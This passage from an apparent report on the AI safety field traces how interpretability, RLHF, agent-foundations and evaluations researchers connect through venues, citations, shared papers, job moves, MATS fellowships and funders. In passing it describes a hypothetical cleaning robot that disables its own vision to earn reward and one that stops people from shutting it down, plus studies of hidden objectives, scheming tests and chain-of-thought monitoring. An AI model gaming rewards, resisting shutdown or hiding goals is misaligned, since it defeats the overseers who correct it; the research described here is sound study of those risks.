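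AI safety still has almost no conference of its own that publishes reviewed proceedings. SaTML also covers privacy and fairness, and IASEAI also covers ethics. The Technical AI Safety Conference (TAIS) deals only with safety, but its 2026 edition was a free one-day meeting in Oxford with talks and posters. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, lists among its past events a 2026 conference on AI control, which studies how to limit the damage an untrustworthy system could do. Neither conference seems to publish reviewed proceedings.

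ODYSSEY, the 2025 conference in the ILIAD series, is the clearest exception. Its organisers paid reviewers and published proceedings, which appeared after Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had finished collecting data in July 2025. The proceedings contain nine papers on the mathematics of alignment, which are too few and too specialised to make ODYSSEY a general conference for the field.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs one of the main general AI conferences, made a larger change when it announced a special track on alignment for its January 2026 meeting (AAAI, 2025). The topics included reward modelling, interpretability and evaluation, so work from three of the four groups clearly fit. Agent foundations was not listed by name, but authors could choose "controllability" or "superintelligence" as a keyword. The index dblp's *40th AAAI 2026* (2026) lists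 the track's papers under their own heading, so anyone building a corpus will find them easily.

*The Alignment Journal*, which Iliad is helping to set up, began inviting selected authors to submit papers in September 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It is unlikely to bring the four groups together, because a theorist's typical paper has a much better chance of fitting the journal than an evaluator's. The editors say they will normally reject, without review, evaluations that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance, benchmark papers, and interpretability papers that report what a model contains without a formal claim about what the findings establish. But they welcome rigorous experiments on misalignment in leading models.

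### Review, speed and credit

The outlets differ in ways that affect both the research and the data about it:

| Outlet | Who checks the work | Speed | Author credit | Citation habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum | Readers vote and comment; moderators or members screen non-members' posts | Immediate for members | Usernames, sometimes pseudonyms | Mostly links in the text |
| Company site | Usually the company's own staff | Whenever the company chooses | A list of staff, or only the company's name | Varies |
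| arXiv | Moderators, without peer review | Usually days | Named authors | Formal reference list |
| AAAI alignment track | Peer reviewers | 99 days from deadline to final decision | Named authors in indexed proceedings | Formal list, which reviewers assess |
| Safe AI Workshop | Peer reviewers | 27 days from deadline to decision | Named authors, but no proceedings | Depends on where the paper appears later |

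AAAI told reviewers for its alignment track to consider whether each paper "situate[s] itself within the field of AI Alignment" and discusses earlier approaches. This should encourage authors to cite other alignment research, so a citation study of the track might find a more connected field than a study of the same researchers' papers elsewhere.

### How a forum post disappears from a citation network

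The logit lens, for example, is a method that spread from a forum post. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a fixed calculation turns the last layer's output into probabilities for the next word. In 2020 a writer using the name nostalgebraist applied the same calculation to the earlier layers. The results often made sense as provisional guesses, so researchers could watch the prediction form layer by layer.

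Nostalgebraist published this on LessWrong. The Bau Lab, an academic interpretability group, traces the technique to that post in its teaching material, and Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the post and say that mechanistic researchers use the method widely. A citation network built from an index of journals and conferences would nevertheless lose the post:

1. The index creates a record for every paper it covers. It does not cover LessWrong, so the post has no record.
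2. A later paper lists the post among its references. The index looks for a matching record, finds none, and adds no link to the network. The post receives no recorded citations.
3. The post links to earlier research in its text. The index never reads the post, so the post sends no recorded citations either.
4. An analyst builds the network from the remaining links. Someone who has written only posts is missing altogether, and someone who has also written a paper or two appears with very few connections.

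A citation network that omits forum posts can make research groups look much more fragmented than they are. In an invented example, a theorist has written nine forum posts and one conference paper. Interpretability papers cite the posts 30 times, and other theorists cite the conference paper twice. 94% of the theorist's citations come from another group, but the network records only the two from other theorists, so the measured share is zero.

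Papers that cite Gia also seem more insular than they are, because the index drops Gia's posts. If an interpretability paper cites only six other interpretability papers and four of Gia's posts, 60% of its references are within the group. Without the posts, the figure is 100%.

An analyst could recover some of the citations to forum posts by searching reference lists for forum addresses, but recovering the citations from posts would also require collecting the links inside them. Pseudonyms are another problem. The fifth most prolific author in Kirchner and colleagues' foundations cluster was "Diffractor", with 44 articles. If such a person also publishes papers under a real name, they will probably appear in the network as two people.

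Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left blog posts out of *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* because they usually lack useful metadata, meaning machine-readable details such as authors, dates and sources. This was practical for comparing titles and abstracts, but leaving blog posts out of a citation study of agent foundations would be a serious omission. Citation data can also miss work published outside forums. OpenAlex, for example, held no Anthropic papers when one team searched it.

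Adding forum posts may still change the results less than the logit lens example suggests, because that post is one of the best known in interpretability. Papers probably never cite most forum posts, so a fair test would include all of them.

### Peer review or fast publication

Supporters of peer review argue that forums distribute expert attention badly. The Alignment Journal's plans say that a few online papers attract deep scrutiny while most receive no expert review, and that academic institutions rarely reward informal reviewing. Formal publication also helps researchers build academic careers and shows outsiders, such as funders, which results have passed a check. In their call for papers on PhilEvents, the organisers of the first Critical AI Safety Workshop, planned for October 2026, listed the field's use of forums and other unreviewed outlets among its departures from basic disciplinary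 standards.

The journal's founders criticise traditional journals as slow and machine-learning conferences as too focused on short-term gains in capability. Their remedy is to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper and publish a reviewer's assessment beside each accepted article. They expect to spend about $3,000 on reviewing a paper, compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 they estimate a typical American research paper costs to produce. When they tried a cheaper version at ODYSSEY, the first reports arrived promptly but reviewers were slower to answer authors' replies, which suggests that payment may be better at securing an initial review than a full discussion.

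The main arguments for informal publication are that it is fast and allows open discussion. The Alignment Forum's founders thought that immediate publication and voting by readers would serve a young field better than a journal or conference. The forum's FAQ describes this voting as a kind of "peer review", but that is a loose use of the term, because readers can upvote a post for being interesting or popular without anyone checking its details.

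The logit lens offers some support to both sides. It worked poorly on some models, and researchers later developed a trained version that gave sensible predictions at earlier layers. Saphra and Wiegreffe also note criticism that the logit lens gives a largely incomplete account of what causes a model's answer. A good reviewer might have asked for tests on more models before publication. But nostalgebraist added such tests in May 2021, along with a variation that helped on some models, and thanked two readers by username for suggestions. In the meantime, others had been able to use and criticise the method.

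The number of peer-reviewed venues grew in 2025 and 2026. Besides the AAAI track and the new journal, IASEAI began publishing proceedings through AAAI Press, which registers a permanent identifier for each paper. Safety papers at the three largest machine-learning conferences have also multiplied since 2019.

There is much less evidence that researchers have given up informal publication. *The Alignment Journal* requires authors to post a preprint, and its editors announced their own plans on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The growth at conferences may also come mostly from newcomers who never used the forums. Nobody seems to have followed the same authors over time, which would show whether people who once published only posts now submit their results for review.

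## Papers, people and programmes that linked the groups

Several of the people who later linked the four groups wrote a paper together in 2016.

### Concrete Problems in AI Safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five ways a machine-learning system might cause an accident, using the example of an office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because going around it takes longer (side effects). If it earns rewards for seeing no mess, it might disable its own vision (reward hacking). It might throw away someone's phone because it can't ask people about every object it finds (scalable oversight). While experimenting, it might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet (safe exploration). It might also apply habits that worked in an office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

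Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments on each problem and mostly avoided superintelligence, which they thought could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, presented the paper as a collaboration among scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Its six authors went in different directions:

| Author | Affiliation in 2016 | Later work |
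|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google Brain | Co-wrote the 2017 paper on human feedback, then co-founded Anthropic |
| Chris Olah | Google Brain | Led interpretability research at OpenAI and then Anthropic |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford | Became a professor at Berkeley and co-wrote a 2022 paper on finding what a language model knows from its internal activity |
| Paul Christiano | Berkeley | Worked on RLHF at OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which did both theory and evaluations |
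| John Schulman | OpenAI | Co-wrote the InstructGPT paper and developed the reinforcement-learning algorithm it used |
| Dan Mané | Google Brain | Not closely associated with any of the four groups |

Christiano moved between organisations the most. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024, and returned to ARC in August 2026. A month later he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

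The five problems only partly match what these people went on to do. Scalable oversight leads fairly directly to RLHF, but neither interpretability nor testing for dangerous capabilities is on the list. The discussion of side effects includes one idea close to interpretability, training agents whose goals an observer could easily infer from their actions. It also mentions a robot that stops people from shutting it down, a problem that interested agent foundations researchers too.

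The paper's effect is hard to judge, since its authors presumably wrote it because they already cared about the subject. It also seems to have connected people better than it connected literatures, since Toner and Acharya placed it apart from most technical safety work in their citation map.

### Authors of landmark papers in more than one group

The next table lists three landmark papers from each group and shows which authors also wrote a landmark paper in another group. Each paper introduced a method, concept or test that later researchers built on, and none has more than 40 authors. Many other papers would meet these criteria, so the table illustrates how people could have linked the groups but does not measure the field as a whole.

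| Group | Paper | Authors | Authors shared with another group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | First post in the Circuits thread (2020) | 6 | Chris Olah |
| Interpretability | Anthropic's framework for transformer circuits (2021) | 25 | All 25 |
| Interpretability | Sparse autoencoders for language models (2023) | 5 | None |
| RLHF | Christiano and colleagues (2017) | 6 | Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Paul Christiano |
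| RLHF | Ouyang and colleagues (2022) | 20 | Amanda Askell, Paul Christiano |
| RLHF | Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant (2022) | 31 | The same 25 as in the framework paper |
| Agent foundations | *Logical Induction* (2016) | 5 | None |
| Agent foundations | *Embedded Agency* (2019) | 2 | None |
| Agent foundations | Hubinger and colleagues (2019) | 5 | None |
| Evaluations | Shevlane and colleagues (2023) | 21 | Paul Christiano, Jack Clark |
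| Evaluations | Apollo Research's tests for scheming (2024) | 6 | None |
| Evaluations | METR's paper on time horizons (2025) | 25 | None |

The table contains 26 shared authors. One is Christiano, and the other 25 co-wrote both Anthropic's framework for transformer circuits and its RLHF paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). These 25 are Dario Amodei, Amanda Askell, Yuntao Bai, Tom Brown, Anna Chen, Jack Clark, Tom Conerly, Nova DasSarma, Dawn Drain, Nelson Elhage, Deep Ganguli, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, Tom Henighan, Danny Hernandez, Andy Jones, Nicholas Joseph, Jared Kaplan, Jackson Kernion, Liane Lovitt, Ben Mann, Sam McCandlish, Neel Nanda, Kamal Ndousse, Chris Olah and Catherine Olsson.

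Most of this overlap comes from Anthropic, a young company that put much of its staff on its papers. Some of the 25 ran experiments in both areas, while others probably built the computing systems that both teams used. Without Anthropic's RLHF paper in the table, only Amodei, Brown and Askell would still link interpretability to RLHF. Evaluations has only two links, Christiano and Clark, who both appear on the same paper.

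The table excludes papers with more than 40 authors. Without this limit, it could include the 2022 Anthropic paper on having language models write test questions, which has 63 authors. One of them, Evan Hubinger, would then be the only shared author from agent foundations.

### Moves between laboratories

Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020, and in 2021 he and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Some of the researchers behind the Circuits thread also moved to Anthropic, where they continued to use their method and its name, "mechanistic interpretability". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, these researchers' reports at Anthropic used the term heavily, and it eventually became mainstream.

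RLHF also moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. Amodei and Brown had both worked on the 2017 paper, and Bai and colleagues developed the method further by collecting new human feedback and updating their models about once a week. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI in turn described their aims for InstructGPT using the goal of making models "helpful, honest, and harmless", which they took from a 2021 paper led by Askell, who had worked on InstructGPT before moving to Anthropic.

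This is better evidence of a link than a list of job changes. The author lists show who changed employers, the papers show that they took the method with them, and the reference shows that researchers at the two companies kept reading each other's work. A thorough study would compare what researchers cited before and after they moved.

A second group left OpenAI in 2024. Jan Leike, who co-wrote both the 2017 paper and InstructGPT and had co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" project, joined Anthropic in May. Schulman followed in August but left Anthropic early in 2025.

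These moves brought several specialities together at Anthropic. In March 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others at the company published an experiment in which one team trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and four other teams tried to discover what it was. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders. Leike, Olah and Hubinger, who had helped to shape RLHF, interpretability and the theory of deceptive alignment respectively, were among the co-authors.

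But a company that hires the leaders of three groups can produce papers like this without any contact with other companies. The moves that connected the specialities at Anthropic presumably also weakened some connections at OpenAI.

### Fellowships

Fellowship programmes create links on a larger scale. The biggest seems to be MATS, which has trained more than 527 researchers since late 2021. They have produced more than 200 papers. According to MATS's analysis of its selection process, it received about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme and offered about 120 places, with about 100 mentors. In 2026 it began running three programmes a year. SPAR, LASR and PIBBSS are similar programmes, and some people go through more than one.

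MATS fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a project, usually in Berkeley or London. For the projects run by Anthropic's mentors, the mentors first pitch ideas, and fellows try some out for about a week and state their preferences. Each fellow then joins a project with a main mentor and sometimes others. MATS also lists mentors from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, AISI, METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

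MATS sorts projects by method, so its largest track combines interpretability, scalable oversight and evaluations, which all involve hands-on experiments. Agent foundations fits better in a separate theory track. The programme therefore mixes the other three groups with each other more than with agent foundations.

Some fellows took skills and contacts from MATS to other groups. Hubinger mentored Marius Hobbhahn, who wrote about mechanistic interpretability and later led the evaluations group Apollo Research. Hobbhahn said that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because its founders got to know each other there. Joseph Bloom learned interpretability from Neel Nanda and now leads AISI's work on model transparency. Nina Panickssery, another of Hubinger's fellows, wrote a paper on steering a language model through its internal activity, which won an award at the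 2024 ACL conference, a venue most mechanistic interpretability researchers still neglected.

MATS chose these people to advertise the programme, so they can't show what usually happens. Its surveys are somewhat more representative. In 2024, 72 people replied, or 46% of those who had taken part in the first four programmes. Of those who replied, 63% had met a research collaborator and 54% a mentor or adviser, while 15% had made none of the connections that MATS asked about. Of the 123 respondents in 2025, 32 credited the programme with improving their skills, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor.

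These figures don't show whether the new contacts came from another research group. An interpretability fellow who meets five other interpretability researchers gains potential collaborators without linking two groups. MATS could find out by recording what each fellow worked on beforehand, which group the mentor belonged to, and who the fellow co-wrote papers with over the next few years.

Co-authorship data would also miss part of the effect, because the most common publications in the 2024 survey were LessWrong posts, which 45% of respondents had written.

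### Common funders

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, funded two groups that had little else in common. In 2017 it announced grants of $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI, each over three years. It therefore supported both MIRI's work on agent foundations and the company where much of the early work on RLHF took place. The grants are on public record, but there is little sign that they brought MIRI's theorists and OpenAI's engineers closer together.

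Funding probably creates more contact between groups when it goes through a fellowship. A donation to MATS, for example, supports both interpretability and evaluations research, and the fellows share an office. For autumn 2026, MATS offered each fellow $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing.

Funding also spreads opinions about whose work is good. The host of *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, had recommended MATS to the Survival and Flourishing Fund while advising it, and had donated to MATS himself. MATS had recently begun sponsoring his show. Thomas Larsen, a former MATS fellow, became a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which also funds AI safety projects. People who know several groups can direct money to good work that a specialist might overlook, but they may also favour people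 they already know.

### Joint research agendas

Joint agendas are meant to bring together people from different groups. The 2025 list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability had authors from Apollo Research and METR. In July 2025, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and about 40 others argued in a paper that developers should protect people's ability to monitor a model by reading its chain of thought. Their co-authors included Nanda and Bloom from interpretability, Elizabeth Barnes of METR, and Shane Legg, who had co-written the 2017 paper on human feedback. Hubinger and Vladimir Mikulik, who had co-written *Risks from Learned Optimization* with three others, were also co-authors. All four groups had some connection to the paper.

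Like the paper by Shevlane and colleagues, though, it mainly required its authors to agree. The hidden-objective experiment probably involved much more collaboration.

Agendas from 2026 link the groups in other ways. The survey by Barez and colleagues brings together both interpretability communities. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) sets out a plan that combines the subjects of several groups. ARC hopes to explain why a network behaves as it does in training, use those explanations to predict what it will do in new situations, and use the predictions to design a better training objective. The approach is mathematical, but Christiano considers it quite similar to the most ambitious kind of mechanistic interpretability. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete.

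### Whether the links depend on a few people

The early links between groups seem to have depended on a handful of people. In the table of landmark papers, removing Christiano and Clark would cut the evaluations group off from every other group. In the 200-paper network, a small minority of authors with several affiliations held most of the central positions, partly because of how the network was built.

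The network probably depends less on any one researcher now. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, so it could lose almost any one mentor without much damage. Some of its fellows have also become mentors, including Hobbhahn and Panickssery. MATS had counted more than 115 papers when it advertised its ninth programme, and more than 200 by the second half of 2026. At this rate of growth, losing one researcher should matter less each year.

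A few mentors have had an outsized influence. Four of the 13 former fellows profiled on MATS's home page had worked with Hubinger. Many of the 13 took part in the early programmes, when there were fewer mentors, so this may be weak evidence about the programme today.

The field may also have gone from depending on a few people to depending on a few organisations. If Anthropic stopped publishing, or if MATS lost its main donors, many links could disappear at once. Agent foundations is most at risk, because it has fewer employers and makes up a smaller part of the largest fellowship. Nobody seems to have measured how many collaborations between groups would remain without MATS. An analyst could start by removing MATS papers from a co-authorship network and counting the links that disappear.

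### Whether shared programmes narrow the range of ideas

People who learn from the same mentors and apply to the same donors may come to think alike. One MATS alumnus wrote that the most valuable part of the programme was "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". Newcomers can learn a field efficiently this way, but they also pick up any mistakes those researchers share.

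Shared mistakes are dangerous because they make different approaches fail together. If five approaches each have a 50% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is about 3%. If the approaches all rest on the same assumption, that chance could be as high as 50%.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano put the large majority of current alignment research into three categories: influencing what models learn from training, preventing them from doing harm, and detecting misalignment. He thought the methods within each of the first two categories could easily fail together, and that detecting misalignment would not help much without a good way to fix it. He guessed there was a 20–30% chance of existing methods breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He did not blame funders or fellowships for these weaknesses, and he had a reason to stress them because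 he was recruiting for an organisation that offers an alternative.

MATS's selection process gives the worry some support. For the experimental track in summer 2026, research skills made up half of an applicant's score, technical ability 35% and softer skills 15%. MATS then multiplied the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience matched the projects they wanted, 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and 0.6 if it was distant. Someone who scored 80 out of 100 on every part would total 80 with matching experience but 64 with distant experience. About 600 people went on to the final stage, so 16 points could easily decide who did. The rule makes sense for choosing people who can start quickly, but it works against anyone trying to move from one group to another.

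Fellows also have limited freedom once they arrive. Many mentors propose the projects themselves, and one warns applicants not to expect to work on their own ideas. John Wentworth, by contrast, advised newcomers to develop their own agendas.

There is also evidence against the worry. Former fellows founded Timaeus and Simplex, which both brought unfamiliar mathematics into alignment. About 10% of fellows who finished before 2025 have co-founded an organisation. MATS has kept its theory track, and some mentors welcome fellows' own proposals. Newcomers working alone might also have been less original than critics imagine. Larsen said that before MATS he was studying a branch of agent foundations mainly because he liked the mathematics, and that the programme gave him a much deeper understanding of which problems mattered.

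MATS already has the data for a fairly good test of whether the programme narrows its fellows' research. It ranks applicants, offers places to those at the top and puts others on a waiting list. The last people to receive offers and the first people on the waiting list should be similar, so researchers could follow both groups for several years and compare their papers. If the fellows' later papers covered a narrower range of topics and cited a narrower range of work, the programme would be a likely cause.
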